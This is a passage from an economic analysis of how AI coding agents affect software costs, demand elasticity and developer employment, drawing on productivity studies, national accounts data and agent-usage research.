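| Releases on GitHub | +30% | −23% | −12% | 2.1 |
| Simulation for 2031, review no faster | +58% | −37% | −20% | 2.0 |
| Simulation for 2031, review as fast as coding | +341% | −77% | −46% | 2.4 |

The November estimate is the best single guide to companies using agents in mid-2026, because it covers whole firms and counts finished work. It gives the central figure, a cost reduction of about 5%. The GitHub releases give the upper end, 12%. At the lower end, the August data are also compatible with no gain in finished software, in which case the fees would make software about 3% more expensive. A small team starting a new product with the newest agents and little old code to review against may well save more than 12%, but the averages for whole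 firms would not show it.

The example in which AI halves developer hours therefore assumes a much larger saving than researchers have measured in finished software, so the near-term threat is smaller. With no new demand, a 14% gain would eliminate about 12% of developer hours instead of 50%. At an elasticity of 1, the lower price would increase orders by about 5%, reducing the loss to about 8%.

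The break-even elasticity, however, stays between 2 and 3 in every row, even as the threat shrinks. A smaller gain means developers need fewer extra orders to make up for it, but it also lowers the price by less. Fees matter most when the gain is small. With the November estimate of 14%, fees of 2% of developer pay give a break-even elasticity of 2.0, fees of 5% give 2.7, and fees of 10% give 6.5. If fees exceed 14%, software costs more than before and no elasticity can restore the lost hours.

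Incomplete pass-through also raises the break-even elasticity. If fees are 5% of pay and suppliers keep half of the saving, the price falls by just over 2%, and the break-even elasticity rises from 2.7 to 5.5.

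## How strongly does demand for software respond to lower cost?

At the savings companies have made so far, the price elasticity of demand for software would have to be between 2 and 3 for developers to keep all their hours. The evidence suggests it is lower, between 0.5 and 2 and probably nearer 1. This evidence is weak because most of what made software cheaper over the past forty years arrived alongside things that increased demand for it, such as the internet and the smartphone.

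### Twenty years of American output

Bessen makes the main case for a strong response, arguing from US data that demand for software has responded elastically to productivity for decades. Software output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, while total output, adjusted for price changes, grew by about 9.3% a year. The ratio of 9.3 to 3.9, about 2.4, isn't necessarily the elasticity, and Bessen doesn't calculate it.

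Dividing growth in software output by growth in output per developer doesn't give the price elasticity of demand. Output growth is roughly the growth in output per developer plus the growth in the number of developers, so the ratio is above 1 in any period when the profession grew, whatever made it grow. Suppose output per developer rises by 4% a year and buyers ignore prices, but new devices and rising incomes lead them to order 9% more software each year. The ratio is then 2.25, although the elasticity is zero.

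Demand for software has grown for many reasons besides lower cost. Fleming (2024), in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*, notes that at the start of the century internet use was limited, the iPhone had not launched, and cloud computing in its present form did not exist. Demand can also fall for reasons unrelated to cost. American companies' real investment in software rose by 24.8% in 1999 and fell by 0.5% in 2002, according to *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment*, a data series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. The internet boom ended between those years, but programming did not become much harder.

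Dividing by productivity also assumes that prices fell as fast as productivity rose, which seems about right for these years. Official figures cited by Fleming show that software prices fell by 1.8% a year between 2007 and 2022, while American prices overall rose by roughly 2%. Software therefore became about 4% a year cheaper relative to everything else, probably because computers and other inputs were getting cheaper too. In the central estimate for AI coding agents, however, finished software per developer rises by 14% but the cost falls by only about 5%. If buyers respond to AI as they did to earlier price cuts, developers will get much less new work for each hour they save.

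### The years since ChatGPT

The FRED series is probably the one Bessen used for output, because it also grows by 9.3% a year between 2003 and 2025. Its growth slowed from 9.5% a year before 2022 to 8.3% a year afterwards, even though output per developer was growing faster. A second official measure, FRED's *Real Sectoral Output for Information*, covers only software publishers, whose output rose by 11.4% in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.1% in 2025. Neither series shows the surge that very elastic demand would produce if AI had made software much cheaper.

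This is a weak test, however, because investment grew by 14.9% in both 2021 and 2022, which makes the following years look slow. The effect would also be small. If all software had become 5% cheaper, an elasticity of 2 would have added about 10% to orders, spread over several years in which annual growth ranged from 6.7% to 11.1%. Most companies in that period had only coding assistants, which Chen and Stratton found did not significantly raise the amount of finished work, so most of the speed-up in output per developer must have had other causes.

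The growth figures may be partly noise. Output growth of 8.3% and productivity growth of 6.0% imply that the number of developers rose by about 2% a year, or roughly 140,000 in three years. Bessen reports a rise of more than 400,000 between ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and February 2026. The two periods differ by a few months, which is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### How statisticians price software

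Statisticians estimate software output by dividing what companies spend on software by a price index, so any error in the index also affects the output and productivity figures. Fleming describes how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, does this for three kinds of software. The bureau can track prices for packaged software, which a publisher sells to many customers. It cannot do so for custom software, which a contractor writes for one client, or in-house software, which a company writes for itself, because no two projects are the same.

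The BEA estimates in-house software production from the number of programmers and systems analysts and their wages. It multiplies their pay by about 2 to cover other costs, then halves the result because it assumes they spend half their time on new software. A company with ten programmers earning $100,000 each counts as producing about $1 million of software a year. If AI lets the same ten people write twice as much, the figure is still about $1 million. Measured real output doubles only if the price index falls by half.

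For custom and in-house software, the index has traditionally relied partly on wages. Suppose a project takes 100 hours at $100 an hour, and a year later it takes 80 hours at $103. Its cost has fallen 18%, from $10,000 to $8,240, but an index based on wages alone rises 3%. Q/P Management Group's *Price Indexes for Custom and Own-Account Software* (2006), a report the bureau commissioned, lists this neglect of productivity among the leading criticisms of the method. The bureau now adjusts for productivity growth, but Fleming argues that the adjustment is too small.

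Fleming estimates that the price of software that companies' IT departments produce fell 6.4% a year from 2015 to 2021, compared with 2.0% in official figures. His estimate is uncertain. A summary of an earlier version, The Productivity Institute's *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software*, put the gap between his figure and the official one at 6.5 percentage points a year instead of 4.4, for a period one year shorter. Byrne and Corrado, whom Fleming cites, found that prices fell 5.5% a year from 1994 to 2004, 3.5% from 2004 to 2008 and 4.1% from 2008 to 2014.

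Q/P Management Group also reviewed studies of particular products, in which researchers adjusted prices for changes in quality. Spreadsheet prices fell by about 15% a year in the late 1980s. The only independent study of custom software it found covered 160 projects at one Indian company between 1999 and 2002. Prices fell by 5% a year when clients paid for the hours worked but rose by 9% a year under fixed-price contracts. One company is weak evidence, but the difference would make sense if contractors keep the savings under fixed prices.

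### What better prices do to the elasticity

If software prices fell faster than the official index shows, output and productivity also grew faster than the official figures show. The table adds each correction to the official growth rates for 2003 to 2025, when output per developer grew by about 4.3% a year. It assumes that software prices fell relative to other goods as fast as productivity rose. The last three columns show the elasticity if orders would have grown by 0%, 4% or 8% a year at constant prices.

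| Price index | Output growth | Productivity growth | Elasticity, 0% | Elasticity, 4% | Elasticity, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 9.3% | 4.3% | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Byrne and Corrado (2.3 points more) | 11.6% | 6.6% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Fleming (4.4 points more) | 13.7% | 8.7% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Earlier version of Fleming (6.5 points more) | 15.8% | 10.8% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Better price data move the elasticity estimates closer to 1, whether they started above or below it. The corrections come from shorter periods than the one in the table, so the decimals mean little. No price index can show whether the elasticity is above or below 1, because that depends on whether orders would have grown anyway by more or less than 5% a year, the growth rate of the number of developers.

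### Earlier tools as precedents

Bessen also argues from precedent. Earlier tools raised productivity without shrinking the profession, so he expects the same of a further 50% gain.

At 3.9% a year, however, a 50% productivity gain takes more than ten years. If AI delivered it in three years, software output would have to grow by 14.5% a year to keep the same number of developers employed, compared with about 4% a year if the gain took ten. Since 2000, real investment in software has grown by at least 14.5% only in 2021 and 2022. The precedents are therefore reassuring about gradual gains but offer little evidence about sudden ones.

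The 1990s are a rougher but more useful comparison because software prices fell quickly then. FRED's *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Information*, the official price index for software publishers, fell by two-thirds between 1987 and 1998, or about 10% a year. It then rose by almost 1% a year until 2006.

| Period | Publishers' prices, per year | Real investment in software, per year |
|---|---|---|
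| 1987 to 1998 | −9.8% | +16.5% |
| 1998 to 2006 | +0.9% | +8.8% |

Software investment grew by almost 9% a year in the later period even though prices hardly moved, which suggests that other forces drove much of the demand. In the earlier period, prices fell about 11 percentage points a year faster and investment grew about 8 points a year faster. If investment would have grown at the later rate without the faster price declines, the elasticity is roughly 0.7. This estimate is rough, partly because the price index covers publishers while the investment figure covers all software. The personal computer spread mainly in the earlier period, and if it raised demand more than the internet did in the later one, the true elasticity is lower. The index may also have missed price cuts after 1998, in which case the elasticity could be higher.

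Publishers' productivity is also a poor precedent because it probably doesn't track how fast programmers write code. Publishers' output per hour rose more than thirteenfold between 1987 and 1998, according to FRED's *Labor Productivity for Information*, and was about the same in 2003 as in 1998. Coding speed is unlikely to have followed that pattern. A publisher's measured output also rises when it sells more copies of a program it has already written, which creates little work for developers.

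### Evidence from visas and from Copilot

A cleaner estimate requires a change in the cost of software that didn't also change how much of it people wanted at a given price. Economists have tried using immigration, because visa rules affect how many computer scientists American companies can hire.

Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015), in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists in the United States*, used a model of this job market to simulate what would have happened by 2004 if companies could not have hired more foreigners than they could in 1994. In the simulation, computer scientists' pay was 2.8% to 3.8% higher and their total employment was 3.8% to 9.0% lower. Dividing the employment effect by the pay effect implies that a 1% rise in pay cuts employment by roughly 1% to 3%.

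A productivity gain that works like a wage cut adds jobs when that response is above 1, so these figures are more encouraging than the output data. They imply a price elasticity between 1.3 and 5 if pay is 60% of the cost of software and companies can substitute a little between developers and other inputs (a substitution elasticity of 0.5). But the figures come from a model whose settings the researchers chose to fit the market's history. The size of the wage effect depends on the model's setting for how sensitive employers are to pay, so it is not independent evidence of that sensitivity.

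Bound, Khanna and Morales later extended the approach so that computer scientists' innovations also make every IT company more productive. They acknowledge that the results are only as credible as the model's assumptions, but they chose a model because natural experiments in this market are hard to interpret. Doran, Gelber and Isen, for example, compared companies that won and lost visa lotteries. Winning did not raise a company's employment, presumably because the losers hired someone else who was just as productive. Such a lottery leaves the cost of programming unchanged, so it can't show how demand responds when the cost falls.

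Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that GitHub Copilot cut quarterly technical hiring by 29% at companies that adopted it because of a scheduled contract review, though headcount had not changed after a year. The 29% drop already includes any hiring for extra software those companies decided to produce, so new demand did not make up for the hours saved in the first year.

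### More apps, more code

People have published far more software since coding agents arrived in early 2025. Demirer and colleagues document the increase in app stores, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) documents it on programmers' own sites.

| What people publish | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| New apps a month, Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 (April 2026) |
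| New apps a month, Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 (mid-2026) |
| New extensions a month, Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 (mid-2026) |
| Uploads of code to public GitHub projects | +15% a year on average | +80% (year to early 2026) |
| New Python packages, on the registry PyPI | +1% a year (late 2022 to early 2025) | +23% a year |
| New Rust packages, on the registry crates.io | +19% a year (late 2022 to early 2025) | +123% a year |
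| Projects a month that people present on the programmers' forum Hacker News | 823 (early 2022) | 3,846 (average of the past year) |

Some of these increases look smaller over a longer period. Google Play had more than 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020, twice the latest figure. Python packages grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT, so their recent growth is only a return to that rate. Malo and colleagues warn that spam and changes in registries' rules could have affected the package counts. Still, agents are the most likely common cause, because so many series turned upwards at about the same time.

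Demirer and colleagues found that as the number of new apps grew, their total early use stayed flat on the Apple and Google stores and continued an earlier fall on Chrome. Total use would have risen if AI were producing thousands of niche apps with small but real audiences. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. So the additional apps found few users, at least in the short time the researchers could observe.

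An extreme case is the Craft suite, a set of open-source replacements for programs such as Photoshop, Word and Excel. Malo and colleagues counted 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code after 12 days of public work, much of it by AI agents. The project's files had been downloaded more than 4 million times, including automatic updates. In the project's own plans, the typical application was rated about 50% ready for real work. A count of new software would include all 12 applications, but little of the suite was finished software that people rely on.

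Even before agents existed, free software showed that when software becomes cheap to make, much of the increase is software that no one else wants. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that of about 125 million projects on GitHub, only about 10 million have ever received a star, the site's equivalent of a bookmark. Price cannot explain the lack of interest in the unstarred projects, because they cost nothing to use. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since many of them were exercises or private experiments that nobody meant to share.

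### Whether anyone pays

Use of software can grow without bringing in money to pay for writing more of it. Koren and colleagues describe Tailwind, a free toolkit for designing web pages. Its downloads have risen steadily, but its founder says that revenue has fallen by close to 80%. Visits to its documentation are down by about 40%, probably because AI agents now install and use the toolkit for people who never read about it or see what its makers sell.

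Software buying has changed less than software publishing. Malo and colleagues report that packaged software rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while in-house software fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. These national accounts figures would not capture companies getting more programs out of the same staff, because the BEA values in-house software by developers' pay. They would also count at least some spending on AI subscriptions as software investment, so part of the recent growth may be revenue for AI companies.

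Surveys capture activity that the accounts miss. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of 1,719 respondents (weighted by country) said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because its own staff could make an equivalent with agents. This is partly a switch from buying software to making it in-house. If a thousand companies each write their own tool instead of subscribing to a shared one, there are a thousand new programs, but they meet the same needs. That could mean more work for developers, since each company has to build and maintain its own version, but only if people rather than agents do the building.

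Freelance marketplaces show what buyers spend in total, which should rise as prices fall if demand is elastic. Fiverr's marketplace revenue fell by 15.5% in the year to its latest reported quarter, and its number of active buyers fell by 21.9%. Its managers partly blamed AI. At Upwork, the value of work that clients bought fell by 3.6%. These figures are a warning sign for small contract jobs, but they include design, writing and much other non-programming work. Some clients may also have taken their work to other suppliers instead of dropping it.

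The clearest sign of a growing market in Malo and colleagues' data comes from developer tools. Bruno is a free rival to the commercial program Postman. Its installations through Homebrew, a service for installing Mac software, rose from almost none to more than half of Postman's, while Postman's own installations more than doubled. Bruno evidently did not just take users from Postman, though the data count installations, not sales, and Bruno is older than ChatGPT.

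### Is there unmet demand?

Levie and Willison expect lower costs to release a lot of latent demand, but others doubt there is that much. Slok's evidence for his optimism concerns new businesses, not software. Angelo reports that Slok credits recent graduates' start-ups for a drop in unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24, from 9.2% in September 2025 to 5.6% in March 2026. Angelo objects that this is about people starting businesses rather than existing professions expanding. New companies do need software, but they may also be the readiest to build it with agents.

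Some people who predict growth would benefit financially from it. When GitLab, which sells tools to software teams, argued in May 2026 that agents would expand software engineering, Willison noted that the company depends on more engineers needing paid accounts. GitLab's share price had halved in a year. Levie's company, Box, also sells software to businesses.

The best direct evidence of latent demand is a 2026 Stack Overflow survey. Among the 13,338 respondents who build software in-house, 77.3% build small scripts, 63.0% build internal tools for their team, and only 18.6% said they were replacing paid products, according to Malo and colleagues. Much in-house building therefore meets needs that no supplier was serving, but these are mostly small jobs. In Bessen's model of demand, buyers start with the uses they value most, so the uses that become worthwhile after a price cut are the least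 valuable. Even a large number of new scripts may therefore create little paid work.

Some evidence also supports Schmidt's view that companies are short of ideas for software. Jellyfish suggested that cautious companies spend the time AI saves on minor bugs, as they would if good ideas were scarce. But they would do the same if reviewers were too busy to approve anything ambitious, so this doesn't settle the question. Under either explanation, price is not the main constraint, so a cheaper first draft of the code would bring few new orders.

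Users' time probably limits how much demand for consumer apps can grow as software gets cheaper. Software that runs unattended inside companies doesn't have that limit, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to count. If demand does respond strongly to lower cost, the response is most likely there, so its absence from app stores is weak evidence against a strong response.

### What range the evidence allows

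The evidence leaves a range of about 0.5 to 2 for the price elasticity of demand for software. Most of the corrected figures, and the comparison with the 1990s, fall between 0.7 and 1.6. An elasticity above 2 would mean that falling prices explain almost all the growth in American software output since 2003, leaving hardly any role for smartphones, the cloud or rising incomes. Only the immigration model allows values far above 2, and its result depends on its settings. An elasticity below 0.5 would mean that orders grew by about 8% a year regardless of price. They did grow that fast between 1998 and 2006, but official statistics probably understate how much prices fell in those years.

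This range is a judgement about how demand responds over several years. The response is probably smaller in the first year, because companies need time to plan and pay for projects. The range also reflects past price cuts, which reached new users and new kinds of device. Demand may respond less now if the market is already better supplied, as it was for cloth in the twentieth century, or more if cheaper software reaches whole industries that have barely begun to automate.

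The central estimate for coding agents is that developers would work 12% fewer hours if orders did not change. An elasticity of 0.5 would reduce that loss to about 10%, and an elasticity of 2 would reduce it to about 3%. Both figures assume that buyers get the whole saving and that paid developers do all the extra work.

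## Who would do the extra work: developers, AI agents or people who are not programmers?

Developers would probably get only part of the extra work that cheaper software creates. In the coding sessions that researchers have studied, AI agents already make most of the detailed decisions. People in other occupations also use agents to build small tools. Developers still decide much of what to build and are responsible for the result. How much new software needs them is the least measured part of the question.

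### What the coal story leaves out

A better steam engine still burns coal, but a better agent can remove the developer from a task altogether, and then no amount of extra demand creates work. In general:

developer hours = pieces of software × share that developers work on × hours they spend on each

Suppose developers spend 100 hours on 100 pieces of software. Cheaper production triples the number of pieces to 300, but agents do so much of the work that developers spend only a quarter as long on each. Developers' hours fall to 75, and the number of pieces would have had to quadruple to keep them at 100. If unsupervised agents or people who are not programmers make half of the 200 extra pieces, developers work on only 200 of the 300 and their hours fall to 50.

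Tripling is a generous assumption. In the earlier example, where software costs 100, including 60 for developer pay, cutting developer hours by three quarters lowers the total cost to 60. Orders triple at that price only if the elasticity is about 2.2, slightly above the range supported by evidence on software demand. At an elasticity of 1, orders grow by two-thirds and developers work 42 hours for every 100 they worked before.

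Companies' savings so far have been much smaller, so it matters less who does the extra work. At an elasticity of 2, the expected loss of about 3% of developers' hours grows to 8% if developers do only half of the extra work. At an elasticity of 0.5, the difference is at most two percentage points.

### Work that agents take over

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each user instruction led to about ten agent actions on average, and about sixteen when the user also left most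 of the planning to Claude.

These shares of decisions don't translate directly into hours, because one planning decision can take a week of meetings while an agent can make twenty execution decisions in a minute. The study also left out agents that run without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic says account for a substantial share of activity. People presumably make a smaller share of the decisions there.

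A developer who supervises several agents at once spends fewer hours on each piece of software, but most people outside the AI companies don't work this way yet. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week of June 2026, about two-thirds of outside users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, never had two agents working at the same time. Among OpenAI's own staff, 29% had five or more running at once at some point that week. Other companies may work like this later, or OpenAI's staff may do so only because their use is unlimited and costs them nothing.

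Agents' share of public code is growing quickly. Malo and colleagues counted 16.5 million public commits in September 2026 that credited an AI tool, about twenty times as many as a year earlier. The count is rough because many developers leave out the credit and copied projects can appear twice. Some projects plan for little human supervision. The instructions for the Craft suite, the set of office and design programs that its makers built in 12 days, tell agents to work on their own and to ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets. Even so, 876 people from outside the project submitted code changes.

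### Tools that people build for themselves

Schmidt expects most of the new software to come from people who never employed a developer. Figures from OpenAI seem to support him. The company reports that the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold in organisations between August 2025 and early June 2026. According to The Next Web, non-developers make up 20% of Codex's five million weekly users, or about a million people.

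These figures do not measure how much software non-programmers make. Johnston and colleagues, who used the same kind of data, sorted users by what they asked Codex to do, so an engineer who mostly drafts memos counts as a non-developer and an accountant who mostly writes scripts counts as a developer. The growth therefore shows that people use Codex for more kinds of work, much of which produces no software.

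Anthropic inferred each user's occupation from the content of the session and told its classifier not to treat coding as a sign of a coding job. Among sessions that changed code, 34% of those by people in software occupations ended in success verified by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 29% for other occupations. But each group chose its own tasks, and a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses is probably easier to write than an engineer's change to a payment system. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

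Knowledge of the problem mattered more than occupation. Sessions reached verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28% to 33% when the user seemed to be intermediate or above. An accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without having programmed. This should help Schmidt's restaurant owners, who usually know their own business well.

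Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed about 800 American employees who had built tools with AI coding apps. In results published by the news site KRDO, 56% were making something that customers or the public would see, and 54% said most or all of their tools were still in use. The survey included only people who had built something, so it cannot show how common such people are.

The effect on developers depends on what the new tool replaces. If a teacher makes a gradebook that nobody would have paid for, developers neither lose nor gain work. A tool that replaces a subscription reduces their work. For example, a supplier with 1,000 customers who each pay $5,000 a year might spend 40% of its revenue on developers who cost $200,000 each. If 200 customers build their own versions with agents, there are 200 more programs, but the supplier loses $1 million in annual revenue and can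 afford two fewer developers.

Malo and colleagues point out that a customer need not copy the whole product. A department that only records, trims and shares video clips can build just those functions. But it must pay for checking, hosting, repairs and failures, costs that a supplier spreads over many customers. Building therefore makes most sense for small, self-contained tools. Laycock (2026) argues similarly in *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern* that making an app over a weekend is different from building software for a large company. She is chief technology officer of Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sells software development to large companies.

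Tools built by non-programmers might also create work for developers later. In *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers in the Age of AI Coding*, Rutt, who has spent his career building software companies, argues that each program creates a need for others. A company that builds a customer database soon wants reports, backups and a phone version, and has to connect them all. Rutt gives no data on how often a company then hires a developer.

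### Why people may remain necessary

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their Normal Tech essay that writing code was never the main constraint on software. They divide the work into three layers:

- Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying what the software should do and planning.
- Executing covers designing the software and writing the code.
- Delivering covers testing the software, connecting it to other systems, maintaining it and answering for it.

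They argue that agents have compressed the middle layer and had little effect on the outer two. As evidence, they cite Demirer and colleagues' finding that releases rose only slightly while lines of code rose eightfold.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deciding resists automation because it depends on what users want, what rivals are doing and what the law requires. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every company can use it to do so, and people compete on harder decisions instead. Delivering resists automation because someone must answer for failures. They expect liability law and industry rules to keep people responsible even if AI becomes reliable, with engineers supervising agents much as an operator controls a crane. This part of the argument depends on what societies choose to require, so a change in the rules would refute it but better AI would not.

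They also claim that even instant, perfect execution would change little from here. Their evidence includes studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If coding takes 9% of the time, removing it lets a developer finish about 10% more work. At 61%, the gain is about 150%. The claim is safe at the low end but doubtful at the high end, unless agents had already removed most of the coding time.

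The number of jobs also depends on whether the outer layers, deciding and delivering, stay the same size. Suppose a feature takes 25 hours of deciding, 40 of executing and 35 of delivering. If agents cut execution to 5 hours and nothing else changes, the feature takes 65 hours, and orders must rise by 54% to keep developers fully occupied. If the extra code also makes deciding and delivering take 50% longer, the feature takes 95 hours, and orders need to rise by only 5%. Fortune (2026) describes a slide of Narayanan's from July that shows the outer layers growing in this way. Developers' hours are safer in that case, but software hardly becomes cheaper, so there is little reason to expect a surge in orders.

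Narayanan and Kapoor expect that non-programmers will not take over the work. They note that the languages Fortran, COBOL and SQL each raised hopes that ordinary people would write their own programs, but this never happened because the hard part was judgement. Anthropic's results support their view that judgement matters, but suggest that accountants and managers often have enough of it to build their own tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people other than today's engineers may fill the new roles.

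Bessen's argument also relies on humans doing the design and checking, but he thinks this work adds to demand, because developers use AI to design products that more people want.

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports a November survey in which users and non-users of agents agreed almost unanimously that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. The survey also found that users now share with agents two tasks that only people did in 2025, because agents have become better at planning and handling context. A developer can remain fully responsible for a program while spending far fewer hours on it.

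### Agents that plan and check

Rutt doubts that developers can keep moving up to higher-level work, because AI is getting better at that work too. Today's tools write routine code, but later ones may design whole systems or turn a company's needs into a specification. He still leans towards expecting jobs to grow, since a model cannot yet settle a dispute between a sales director and a compliance team on a limited budget.

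Agents are already moving into the work around code. In Anthropic's data, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over seven months, while the share spent operating software, which includes installing and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. People still direct these sessions, so the data do not show that people have stopped doing this work.

Malo and colleagues report that a model released in April 2026 succeeded half the time on METR benchmark tasks that would take a skilled person about 17 hours, though METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The model succeeded four times out of five on tasks that would take a skilled person 3.1 hours.

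The difference between those success rates greatly affects developers' hours. Suppose checking a result takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, and a developer redoes every failure by hand. At 50% success, developers still spend 60% of the original time on the task. At 80% they spend 30%, and at 100% they spend only the 10% needed for checking. Retries by the agent would lower the first two figures, while failures that are hard to spot would raise them.

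METR no longer updates this series, so it leaves out the agents of late 2026. Malo and colleagues extrapolate the trend since 2023 and estimate that agents would complete a 40-hour task half the time by about December 2026. Their estimates of when agents would reach 80% success on tasks that take a working month range from September 2028 to August 2030. Such projections have been too slow before. When the same researchers fitted a trend only to models released before coding agents arrived, all eight later models did better than it predicted.

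Newer agents do well at building small applications. On Vibe Code Bench, a model gets a short description of a web application and up to five hours to build it. In October 2026, nine recent models passed 86% to 92% of the functional tests. The benchmark supplies a prepared environment and does not test security, connections to a company's other systems or maintenance. On another benchmark, SaaSBench, agents still struggle to set up and connect the parts of large business systems.

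Software can pass its tests and still be wrong. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised an agent and caught a physically invalid calculation that had passed its numerical tests. A shop's booking page rarely needs this kind of expert check, but software for tax, medicine or engineering does. So for now, developers' work on small applications seems much more at risk than their work on large or regulated systems.

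### Two models of the remaining work

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, separates execution (producing a first version of something) from evaluation (judging whether it is correct). In his example, execution makes up 60% of the tasks in one occupation and 40% in another. People initially do all the execution and half of the evaluation. If human execution work falls by 10%, total human work falls by 7.5% in the first occupation and 5.7% in the second.

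The losses in the illustration are much larger if agents take over all the execution. Human work per unit in the first occupation then falls from 0.8 to 0.2 (half of the 40% that is evaluation). That is a quarter of the original, as in the example of tripled software volume, so output would have to quadruple to keep everyone employed.

Gan's model assumes that people must do some of the evaluation however capable AI becomes, because certification and legal responsibility require a person. The model therefore cannot show that people will remain necessary. Its employment calculation also holds output fixed, so it leaves out any rebound.

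In a second part of the model, output grows and the remaining human work could become more valuable. Suppose machines check a fifth of all output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If output doubles, machines still check a fifth and the number of human checkers stays the same, only 40% gets checked. Companies then have a reason to pay more for people who can check, or to accept more unchecked work. The slow code reviews at companies that adopted agents are consistent with this. Gan adds that people may learn to evaluate by doing execution work, so hiring fewer beginners would reduce the number of experienced evaluators, but only years later. He has not tested that prediction.

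Gan's employment data do not settle the question either. He scored 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, an American database of occupations, and found that execution-heavy white-collar occupations had grown more slowly in every period since 2012. The pattern did not change after 2022, so AI is unlikely to be its main cause.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a market of 300 people and 25 firms in which output responds to price. AI systems also apply for jobs, at 70% of a human wage. Each AI applies to five firms at a time, while people find openings much more slowly. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who can do the job, add positions when the extra sales justify it, and dismiss people when switching to AI would save enough.

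| Price elasticity | Positions without AI | Positions with AI | Human jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 245 | 291 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 250 | 312 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 263 | 349 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 277 | 367 | 0.8 |

Human job losses are large at an elasticity of 1.5 and nearly vanish at 4 and above. AI does about a third of the work in every case. At an elasticity of 8, firms create 90 extra positions, but even then people end up with no more jobs than before, because AI does work equivalent to all of the extra positions.

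The elasticities of 1.5 and 2 are closest to the estimates for software, which run from about 0.5 to 2. The model only works for elasticities above 1, so it cannot cover the lower part of that range. It also uses the elasticity of demand for a single firm, which is usually higher than the elasticity for a whole industry, so the near-zero losses at 4 and 8 offer developers little reassurance.

Fofanah chose the parameters for illustration and did not base them on software or any other real industry. Wages in the model are fixed, so people cannot keep jobs by accepting lower pay. Each AI fills a whole position, whereas most coding agents now do part of a developer's work. The model also assumes that AI applies for jobs constantly. When AI costs as much as a person, the loss at an elasticity of 2 rises from 12.2 jobs to 27.7, because firms expand less and AI's constant applications still win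 openings. A company that buys a coding agent does not wait for one to apply, so this result probably does not carry over to programmers.

### Signs that the human part is shrinking

Some of these measurements could show, if researchers repeated them, whether developers are keeping their part of the work.

| Measurement | Latest figure | Change that would suggest a smaller human part |
|---|---|---|
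| Planning decisions that people make in Claude Code sessions | about 70% | A steady fall |
| Outside Codex users who never run two agents at once | about two-thirds | Most users run several |
| Longest task an agent completes four times out of five | 3.1 hours | Several working days |
| Agent-written code that survives into developers' commits | 44% | Nearly all of it, without more human editing |
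| In-house builders who say they are replacing paid products | 18.6% | A clear rise by 2028 |

The 44%, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, comes from sessions that open-source developers chose to share, so a repeat would need similar volunteers. Malo and colleagues propose the test in the last row, which concerns customers who build for themselves. It would count against developers only if agents do most of the building.

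A rise in the share of code that AI writes would be weak evidence that work is moving from developers to agents, because developers may still spend as long making decisions and checking the code. Stronger evidence would be companies starting to release agents' changes to important systems without anyone reading them, and their clients, insurers and regulators accepting this. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the lack of data on poorly supervised agents in high-stakes work one of the most serious gaps in the evidence.

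Rutt suggests watching industries that have never had much custom software, such as construction, farming and local government. If they start to hire developers, cheaper software is creating paid work for developers. If their use of custom software grows without such hiring, agents and their own staff are doing the extra work.

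## What has happened to developer employment so far?

The number of American software developers has kept growing since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but companies that adopted AI coding tools have cut back on hiring, especially of beginners. AI explains part of the change, and higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom explain much of the rest, though economists cannot yet say exactly how much.

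### The latest counts

Bessen counts 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, the highest number on record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. That is growth of about 5% a year. Crane and Soto find growth of only about 1% a year, mainly because they count a wider group. They include the occupations with the highest government ratings for the importance of programming. Their 5.7 million "coders" are software developers, computer programmers, web developers, database and network administrators, and some physicists and mathematicians, among others.

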